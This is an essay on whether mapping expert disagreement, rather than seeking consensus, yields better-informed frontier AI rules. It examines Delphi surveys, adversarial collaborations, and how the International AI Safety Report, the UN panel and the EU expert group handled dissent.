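# Mapping Expert Disagreement Instead of Seeking Consensus in AI Policy

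## What rule-makers ask of experts, and what counts as a better-informed rule

Disagreement mapping is a family of procedures that mainly produce a record of who disagrees, on what, how strongly and why. It developed outside computing. Planners tried it on drug policy in the 1970s, and psychologists later used a version of it to settle disputes over experiments. Some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where governments usually turn to a consensus panel, a group of experts who work towards one text or judgment that all or most of them can accept. It is an open question whether the change of method improves the rules, and answering it requires a definition of a well-informed rule as well as a description of the methods.

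### Frontier AI and the people who write rules for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting a contract, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. A frontier AI rule is a law, regulation or official code that binds or guides the developers of frontier models. Legislatures write some of these rules, such as California's statute SB 53. Executive bodies write others or oversee their drafting, as the European Commission does with the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

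Few of these bodies build or test frontier models themselves, and the published evidence is patchier than the volume of research suggests. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Yet Bommasani (2025) pointed out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that data on something as basic as what people use these models for remained minimal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave thin data as a reason for polling experts. Many AI risks have no track record from which to calculate a probability, so estimates have to rely on informed judgment.

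AI also changes faster than legislation. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A capability that a handful of companies control when a bill is introduced may be publicly available before the bill passes. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists on AI policy for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Of those who answered the first questionnaire, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments over the next ten years. One remarked that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed. Scholars of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's risks are hard to foresee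 until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to regulate.

### Two requests to a panel

So officials ask outsiders, and most often they ask what those outsiders agree on. The Singapore Consensus is a current example. Singapore's government convened the meeting behind it in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including people from competing AI companies and state safety institutes. They agreed on a list of research priorities, and said they could do so because agreeing on where research effort should go puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. They described their text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It did not address the rule-maker's question of what the law should require of a developer.

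Bommasani defined scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. There is a good case for wanting such agreement, because it lets legislators favour measures that are technically feasible and supported by research. Bommasani thought AI policy had no proper mechanism for forming it and wanted the conference to supply one, though he did not suppose that AI researchers could agree on everything.

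The other request is "show us where you disagree most, and why". Murray Turoff's *The Policy Delphi* (1975) gives the classic defence of this request. It describes a policy issue as one for which there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An analyst can estimate what a given measure would do, but if the estimate settled the matter for everyone, it would no longer be a policy issue. On this view, a decision-maker wants the group to present all the options with the evidence for each, not to make the decision.

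An early comparison suggests that seeking agreement can hide uncertainty and disagreement among experts. In the 1970s, Nancy Goldstein ran an anonymous survey of experts on the future of steel and ferroalloys alongside a conventional panel on the same subject. The forecasts largely matched. But Linstone and Turoff observed that the panel presented a definitive view with no uncertainty or disagreement, while the survey showed how its participants differed. Someone who read only the panel's report would therefore have been too confident in its forecasts.

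Saeri and colleagues polled 272 experts on AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. Typical estimates of how severe the various risks were clustered around "substantial", a middle level on the survey's scale, but the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. For a government deciding whether to regulate against catastrophe, that disagreement is more useful to know about than the clustering. When each expert named the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

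Turoff's argument is limited because most questions about frontier AI involve both policy and fact. Whether a safeguard still works after someone retrains a downloaded model is a question for experts, and a debate alone would serve an official badly. A map of disagreement also leaves the decision to someone else. Turoff offered his method as a tool for analysing policy issues and said it was not a way to decide them.

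### Three formats

Three procedures come up most often as alternatives to the consensus panel.

In a Delphi study, a group of experts answers several rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and may revise their own. Most Delphi studies aim for agreement, but the policy Delphi, which Turoff introduced in 1969, uses the same process to draw out the strongest opposing views on an issue and the reasons for each. Its organisers may even choose participants who are unlikely to agree.

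In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree research their dispute together. The University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project* requires them to describe each other's positions in terms the other side accepts as fair, agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds, and publish the result together whichever side it favors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one between 22 AI specialists and general forecasters who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century.

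Bridging-based ranking places statements higher when they win support from groups that usually disagree. Software identifies the groups, often from how people have voted on earlier statements. The social media platform X uses a version of this method to decide which of its users' corrections to show under a post.

Bridging-based ranking belongs only partly with the other two. It needs a map of the opposing camps, from which an official could learn a lot, but it then promotes what the camps share. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the usual scoring rule as "diverse approval", which identifies a form of common ground. The statement that divides the groups most cleanly, which a policy Delphi would pursue, ranks lowest. Someone who reads only the top of the list therefore gets the answer to a question about consensus. *Community Notes* (2025), a study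 of the feature on X, points out that such algorithms favour topics on which users can agree and may neglect claims that are contentious but plainly true or false. Those may be the claims a rule-maker most needs to check.

### Three things people call consensus

"The experts agree" can describe at least three different situations.

The simplest form of consensus is unanimity, in which every member accepts the text or at least nobody objects to it. Panels that negotiate wording come closest to it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, works by what Bommasani calls reasoned agreement, with long discussion instead of votes. Requiring unanimity usually makes the text vaguer, since a single member can hold out for weaker wording.

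Opinions converge when experts' answers draw closer together from one round to the next. Researchers measure this by the spread of the answers, for instance with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half. Opinions can converge a long way without anyone endorsing a common position. A narrower spread also doesn't show that anyone heard a good argument, because opinions can converge for other reasons. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed agreement above 75%. It also lists the possibility that experts side with the majority so that the survey will end.

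The most common definition of consensus, by far, is a majority above a threshold. Of the 287 health-science Delphi studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 81% defined consensus as a percentage of similar answers. The threshold ranged from 40% to 100%, with a median of 75%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, a survey of earlier reviews, cites one review that found eleven statistical definitions of consensus and another that found thresholds as low as 20%.

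Whether a panel reaches consensus can depend on the threshold researchers choose. Ojanen and colleagues asked a European panel how likely it was that safety concerns would lead, within a few years, to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models. Of the 22 respondents, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral midpoint. The researchers combined these two neighbouring answers and recorded a high level of consensus at 82%, since they counted anything over 80% as high, over 70% as medium and over 60% as low. Saeri and colleagues set a stricter standard for their ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it. They required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall on the median itself. The European panel reached no consensus by that standard, because only 41% of its answers fall on the median. An official who read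 only the words "high consensus" would not know that half of the answers counted towards it were neutral.

### Four tests of a better-informed rule

Suppose a government drops its consensus panel and commissions a map of disagreement. To find out whether it got a better rule for its trouble, one needs a standard that does not build in the answer. A better-informed rule is one whose makers had the live options, sound evidence and the strongest objections before them, and whose text shows it. Four tests make that usable:

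1. The makers saw the live options.
2. The rule's factual premises held up later.
3. The text presents its value choices as choices.
4. The makers stated what evidence would lead them to change the rule.

An option is live if informed people are proposing it and the rule-maker has the power to adopt it. The test is only whether the rule-makers saw the option in a form its supporters would recognise; they may then reject it. Drafts, consultation records and published reasons can show whether they did. A survey designed to record disagreement can fail this test as easily as a panel can. In the second round of the European study, 80% of respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one of the 19 respondents came from industry, an imbalance Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone drafting a rule from that result would have seen an underdeveloped case for self-regulation.

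Factual premises take longer to judge. The AI Act began from the premise that lawmakers can sort AI systems by intended use and attach duties according to the risk of each use. General-purpose models have no single intended use and fitted this scheme badly, so the premise had weakened before the law was finished, and the final text deals with these models partly under separate provisions. This test is the hardest of the four to fake, but luck also affects it the most, since careful people working from the best evidence of 2024 could still be wrong about 2026 while careless people happened to be right. It is most informative when someone had raised the eventual objection at the time and the rule-makers either dealt with it or never heard it.

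The test about value choices depends on separating empirical disagreements from normative ones, which experts themselves often blur. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, disagreement over who is vulnerable to AI risks was largely empirical, so better data could in principle settle it, while disagreement over who is responsible was largely normative. For example, whether the firms that supply computing power should answer for harm done by other people's AI agents depends on how far back along a chain of causes one thinks blame should reach, which data cannot settle. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises in public arguments about AI risk more finely, into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A legislature that puts the whole burden on developers passes the test if it says that it chose to, and fails if it presents the choice as something experts discovered.

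A measuring scale can also contain value choices that are easy to miss. The severity scale in the same survey placed more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion and "authoritarian lock-in" together at its highest level, though the researchers concede that these may not be equivalent. A regulator who used that definition of catastrophe in a statute would also adopt its implicit weighting of these harms against one another.

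Last, a rule should explain what would change it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, urges policymakers to ask anyone who warns of an AI risk how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Drafters can use the answers to set conditions for reviewing the rule. In the European study, 78% of respondents thought it somewhat or very important to update the AI Act through implementing and delegated acts, which let the Commission adjust details without a new law. Such powers allow changes but don't specify what should trigger them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who gave adversarial collaboration its name, found that people accept a test of their view as fair, then quickly find reasons to dismiss the result if it goes against them. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he includes himself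 among them. Officials defending a law they wrote are probably prone to this too, which is a reason to name the trigger early.

None of the four tests measures whether a rule is popular, legitimate or strict. A ban on AI-made sexual images of real people would be popular almost anywhere, even in a parliament that had never asked whether the required filters can survive retraining. A state legislature that hears from only one company and then passes a bill by the proper votes has made a legitimate law with very little information. A hard cap on the computing power used to train a model would be strict even if its drafters had never heard the objection that models become more efficient and can then be trained within the cap. A light reporting duty could pass all four tests if its drafters had weighed that objection and said so.

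## When to ask a panel for agreement, and how such panels treat dissent

A government that wants expert advice on frontier AI can use what several large panels have already published instead of convening its own. The best known panel produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to support at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The two differ a good deal, particularly in who makes the final decisions.

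### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The rules for the first edition are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They amount to six steps:

1. Each nation that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and the United Nations nominates another.
2. The chair sets the scope and appoints a writing group and a group of senior advisers.
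3. The writers summarise existing research. They have to state where experts agree, and where and why they don't, and they may not recommend policies.
4. The panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts, and a secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.
5. The chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides.
6. The panel sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

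Later editions added more reviewers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists reviewed the team's early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The interim edition of 2024 had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, but by 2026 the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

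The fifth step is the main departure from the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC's principles require it to explain any remaining differing views and to record them on request. Bengio, by contrast, can overrule everyone, so a single reluctant government can't hold out for weaker wording. But the text may not match anyone's opinion. According to a disclaimer in the interim edition, the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it.

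The sixth step gives a right of dissent only to the government nominees. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. The edition cites papers from both camps, but readers cannot tell how many contributors belong to each.

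### Three editions, and one dissenter

Bengio (2024), in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, promised to treat disagreement among experts "with intellectual honesty". Its contributors wrote that they still disagreed "on several questions, minor and major". Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, the first full edition, kept the phrase. The 2026 introduction mentions only that contributors "differ on some points".

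The clearest comparison between the editions is on loss of control, meaning scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

| Edition | Experts involved | How the text describes expert opinion on loss of control | Published dissent by panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate | Two notes, both from Ireland's nominee |
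| January 2025 | 96 | Some consider it implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe | No section for differing views |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe | No section for differing views |

In 2025, readers could distinguish people who expected loss of control from people who only thought it worth taking precautions against. The 2026 summary groups them together. It explains the dispute better than the earlier editions did. Bengio and colleagues trace it to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. These are close to cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. But "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a few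 dissenters. The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues shows that numbers can be collected.

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland was the only panel member to publish a dissent. In his first note, published in the interim edition, he objected that the edition's tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In his second, he asked that future editions cover the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, as well as regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks to society. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. He did not dispute a factual finding in either note. The 2026 edition instead narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns such as human rights to other bodies.

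One dissenter among more than 30 nominees could mean that the drafting satisfied nearly everyone, or that few people wanted to object publicly under their country's name. The later editions have no dissent section, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the original rules also allowed footnotes. The right to record dissent seems to have survived, since the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, updated in July 2025, still mentions that dissenting views can go into the text.

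A country can also disagree by staying away, which a list of dissents would not show. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists the latest panel's members as nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

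### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country or institution. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel mainly produces an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its remit. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026), the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two of the members are American. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria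 Ressa.

The resolution has no rule on differing views. Three months before the vote, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed notes of dissenting opinions and a council that could approve the text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The paper said this would differ from IPCC practice but might suit a panel with a much broader range of subjects.

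The first product was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July. The members describe their mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", although the resolution doesn't mention disagreement. They present the content as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. The table of contents lists a section on evidence gaps but none on differing views. The executive summary states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that science can offer no guarantees. It does not mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, although Bengio's other panel had reported five months earlier that opinions on this vary widely.

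Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They asked it to publish its threshold for declaring agreement and how it handles minority positions, and to set out competing scientific views with the basis for each. Virginia Dignum had herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

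The criticism seems right about the text, though perhaps premature. The panel first met on 3 March, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, so its members had four months to write. The launch press release (United Nations, 2026) promises a first comprehensive report in 2027. In the meantime, strong individual opinions went into the release, where Ressa calls the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. The release quotes no panel members except the two co-chairs, so a member who thought the danger exaggerated had no comparable place to say so.

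### The EU group and its "red lines"

The European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked them first for ethics guidelines, which it published on 8 April 2019. The same day, Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, attacked the guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*.

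Metzinger and a colleague from industry had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They wanted to include lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, gently asked whether the words "non-negotiable" could be removed. Members from industry, and others who wanted a more positive document, then insisted on dropping the term "red lines" as well. Metzinger counted only four ethicists in the group and thought industry had far too much influence.

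The guidelines confirm part of Metzinger's account. They list autonomous weapons and citizen scoring as "critical concerns", where he had wanted prohibitions. A short passage on longer-term concerns covers the most advanced AI, and a footnote records that some people counted superintelligence among these concerns while many others found the idea unrealistic. What happened in the meetings is harder to check, because the description is Metzinger's own. The guidelines don't address his criticism beyond a general disclaimer that the members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every statement.

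Later events make the consensus look less damaging than Metzinger feared. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring. The Act exempts military systems, so the red line on weapons never became EU law. Metzinger called the guidelines the best platform anywhere for the next stage of the debate. The first test of a better-informed rule is whether its makers saw the live options, and the lawmakers did eventually see a ban on social scoring. But an official who read only the guidelines in April 2019 would not have known that some members had wanted outright bans and others had resisted them.

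### What agreement can hide

The philosopher John Beatty gave this problem its usual name in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). He studied a group of American geneticists who had to agree on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation in the 1950s. The question was technically difficult and politically charged, and the geneticists knew they might lose their authority if they disagreed openly. Beatty examined how they weighed the advantages of consensus against those of accurately reporting how much they disagreed. A group like this can jointly accept a public position that several of its members would not defend as their own.

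This can happen without anyone lying. Everyone on such a panel may understand that the text is a joint position, and readers can learn this from the disclaimers in the AI reports. But an official who reads a disclaimer learns only that the panelists disagree about something, and may need to know whether it is the tone of the executive summary or the probability of a catastrophe.

Asking a panel to agree also tends to keep unlikely but severe outcomes out of its report. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a type of model will cause a disaster costing 1,000 units, which a safeguard costing 20 would prevent. Nine say 1% and the tenth says 30%. If the panel reports its typical view, the official sees a 1% chance and an expected loss of 10, so the safeguard looks like a waste of money. The average of the ten estimates is 3.9%, which gives an expected loss of 39 and makes the safeguard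 look worth buying. Taking the average may well be the wrong response, since the tenth expert could be mistaken, but the official can ask for her reasons only if the report mentions her.

Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues discussed a real case, the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection, in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). The IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The range left out any rapid future change in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the available models could not reproduce it, although observations already showed some glaciers speeding up. The IPCC disclosed the omission, adding that faster flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimetres if it grew in line with temperature, and that it could not exclude larger values. Still, a planner who based a sea wall standard on the headline range would have left out the part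 of the problem most likely to flood the town. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought the drive for consensus often leads a group to set aside uncertainties about underlying processes, and they wanted the IPCC to give more room to extreme possibilities.

Consensus was probably not the only reason the assessment had no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed IPCC authors about the omission. In a 2012 article, they attributed it partly to new findings that had broken up an earlier consensus, and partly to how the IPCC had chosen its writing groups and how those groups worked together. A different method of reaching agreement might have produced a projection.

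Defenders of consensus can also reply that a panel is free to agree on a range, including the worst outcomes. In 2021, the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions, but warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres because the behaviour of ice sheets was so uncertain. AI panels have started to do something similar. In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 that they consider plausible, ranging from a complete stall in AI progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

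That answers the complaint about lost extremes reasonably well, but it is less useful to an official who has to choose between the four scenarios. A regulator planning for a stall would write a different rule from one planning for human-level systems, and there is no indication of who expects which scenario or what evidence would change their minds.

A published consensus can also go out of date before anyone revises it. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio added a signed note admitting that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought this out of reach. One person could write such a note in days, whereas a revised consensus would have had to go back through the panel. This is a small argument for publishing signed individual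 notes alongside the collective text, whether or not they disagree with it.

### What agreement is good for

Published disagreement can help people who want to delay a rule. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a small group of scientists, some with industry ties, used the same approach on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. They could succeed without winning the scientific argument, as long as it still looked open. In 2002 the American political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep making the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the climate debate.

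Frontier AI companies have a lot of money at stake in government regulation, so there is no reason to expect better behaviour here. An organised map of disagreement would give their lobbyists a list of quotations from real experts. Journalists may also help them by emphasising the disagreement. When the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared, Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with the dispute and only later mentioned the experts' broad agreement that governments should prioritise understanding the technology. One trade press headline would not delay regulation by itself, but it suggests that when a report contains both agreement and disagreement, the disagreement gets more attention.

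The climate debate provides some evidence for this. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view, held by a small minority of scientists, that it was entirely natural.

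This example counts against both methods. The IPCC had published three consensus reports by 2001, and the newspapers still balanced their coverage with dissenting views, so agreement among experts alone does not stop anyone from finding a dissenter. Leaving dissent out of the document does not keep it from the public either. Metzinger's objections were published the same day as the EU guidelines, under a headline about ethics washing. If the group had printed a dissent statement (a signed objection) with the report, readers would have seen his argument next to the majority's reasons.

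How a panel publishes its disagreement probably matters more than whether it does. Lobbyists can exploit the phrase "experts disagree" because it is true of a panel that splits 95 to 5 and of one that splits evenly. The size of the split and reasons that others can check are much harder to misuse. Signed dissents also help because readers can look up the signatories' employers, whereas the tobacco strategy depended on the public not knowing who was paying. The anonymity of the policy Delphi prevents this check, so its organisers have to collect declarations of interest beforehand and publish at least how many of the people behind each position work for companies that the rule would affect.

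Requiring consensus can also cause delay. If a government waits until experts agree, every holdout has a veto, and a company that wants no rule needs to persuade only a few experts. The UN panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence policymakers need may arrive too late to act on. A demand for unanimity makes this worse. Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a scientific body. In their view, its authority comes from the quality of its deliberation, and a persistent minority that the others can't dismiss improves that deliberation. They recommended that all members accept a conclusion as the group's position while the group reports accurately who still disagrees.

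A minister under pressure would probably find that distinction hard to explain on television. A single agreed text carries considerable political authority, especially between countries. Nominees from China and the United States both advised on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Russia, China and the United States' European allies all voted for the members of the UN panel. I doubt that as many governments would have joined an exercise meant to publish their experts' disputes.

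Agreed texts are also easier to use, because a drafter with a week to write a clause wants one sentence to rely on. United Nations University (2025) advises scientific consensus bodies to stay out of prescriptive policymaking while making sure their work applies directly to the decisions at hand. The International AI Safety Report sometimes does this. Its 2024 and 2025 editions both recorded a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Regulators could act on that, for instance by funding tests for those capabilities before drafting emergency powers.

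In other places the agreement is of little use. The 2025 edition lists several questions on which researchers broadly agreed that progress would be helpful, including what risk thresholds would be sensible for triggering safeguards. A regulator looking for a threshold would find only the question. The experts may well have had thresholds in mind, and a list of their competing proposals, with reasons, would have been a better starting point for a draft.

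### Matching the request to the question

Asking a panel for agreement makes most sense when the question is factual and the experts agree on how to test the answer, such as whether a safeguard survives retraining. It also makes sense late in drafting, when the legislature has made its main choices and a technical annex needs a single definition or reporting format. In these cases a range of opinions is mostly unhelpful to the drafter, but the panel should still state how large a majority supports its answer.

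A regulator should ask a panel to report its disagreements when the choice depends on values, such as how to split the cost of safety between developers and the companies that use their models. A panel that gives a single answer makes a decision that belongs to the legislature. The regulator should also ask for disagreements early, while the options are still open, because an option the panel drops may never reach the people entitled to choose it.

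Officials should ask a panel to map its disagreement about severe and irreversible outcomes, even when the question looks purely factual. They need the extreme estimates and the reasons for them, however few people hold them, because a small probability of an enormous loss can determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost. They don't have to act on the most alarming estimate. If the reasons for it turn out to be weak, they can set it aside and explain why, which leaves a record that the rule-makers considered the objection.

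When a panel includes people from the companies it will affect, requiring unanimity gives those companies a veto over the wording, so allowing signed dissents is a sensible precaution. When outside interests put pressure on the panel and its experts really are close to unanimous, it is safer to publish an agreed text that gives the size of the majority. A map that gives the few dissenters equal space would mislead readers as badly as the newspapers in the Boykoffs' sample did.

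A map of disagreement is useful only if someone in the ministry can judge which of two technical arguments is better. The members of the UN panel warn that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. An agreed text may serve a small regulator in that position better, provided the regulator also gets the two or three objections most likely to matter in its own country and the name of someone to call about each.

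## Choosing the question, the panel and a measure of disagreement

An official should identify the type of disagreement before asking anyone to map it. Evidence could in principle settle an empirical dispute, while a normative one needs somebody with the authority to choose between values. In a definitional dispute, people use the same word for different things and may stop disagreeing once they notice.

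Differences in definition can look like disagreements about facts. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues polled put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% on average, assuming no new safeguards. Forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by the same year. But one tournament counted only disasters that kill about 800 million people, whereas the survey required only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Some of the gap is probably real, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, but nobody can tell how much until both groups answer the same question.

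Most policy questions mix all three. For example, a proposal to require a licence for training models above a certain size raises an empirical question (whether larger models are more dangerous), a normative question (whether a small chance of mass death justifies slowing medical research) and a definitional question (whether "training" includes adapting a model that somebody else built). One way to separate them is to ask each side to suppose that the other is right about the facts. If a critic of licensing would still object if large models were dangerous, more evidence won't resolve the disagreement.

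The choice of format depends on the kind of disagreement. An adversarial collaboration suits an empirical dispute that can be tested before the rule is due, and a policy Delphi suits a normative one. A lawyer and two engineers can probably settle definitions in an afternoon. They should do this first, or the answers to the other questions will be hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues, for example, left the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts because some experts had answered about harm to the systems and others about harm to people.

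### What opposing arguments turn on

*Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, tried this kind of sorting on a large scale. The revised version of September 2026 used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind each one, from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, had said about AI's risks and effects since 2018. It labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. It then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for premises that could not both be true. A clash counted as a root if it would remain after the pair had settled all their other differences.

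On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement, and values only 11%. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, forecasts alone accounted for nearly half of the roots. Values made up a larger share, about a third, in arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds such companions, cited measured falls in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same kind of good as comfort from a person.

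This suggests that experts who argue about AI catastrophe mostly disagree about empirical questions. Regulators still can't count on evidence to settle these disputes in time, since a forecast about 2040 is empirical but no evidence will settle it before legislators vote on a bill. The guests were also mostly arguing about whether AI is dangerous, and values would probably have come up more often if they had argued about who should pay for safety. The sample of companion arguments was so small that its distinctive pattern could be due to chance.

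Two other results from the paper matter for writing a questionnaire. Speakers stated over 90% of their factual premises openly but left about 40% of their values and definitions unstated, so an organiser who wants those has to ask for them directly. Many apparent opponents also weren't contradicting each other. The optimist's and pessimist's conclusions were incompatible in 82% of pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% on jobs and 26% on companions. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which supports the extraction more than the later step, in which the models judged which premises clashed.

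A survey can find patterns that a comparison of arguments misses. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw AI as an agent that might escape control.

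Part of this may come from differing definitions. One respondent complained that people assume anyone warning of catastrophe must be talking about today's language models. Field attributes some of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The short texts barely changed anyone's mind, which is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to be better informed.

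### Who has to be on the panel

It is safer to choose a panel by starting from the policy options under consideration than from a contact list, as organisers often do. For each option, they can then find a few people who would defend it and a few who would have to carry it out. For a licensing rule, that means developers of large and small models, the officials who would process applications, outside safety researchers, and someone who thinks licensing is a mistake.

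The mix of people on a panel can change the result even if nobody changes their view. On a scale from 1 to 5, Field's respondents rated their agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI at 3.13 on average. About two-thirds of them were academics. Weighting academics, industry staff and safety researchers equally lowers the average to 2.80, which moves the panel from slight agreement to slight disagreement. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of just seven people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

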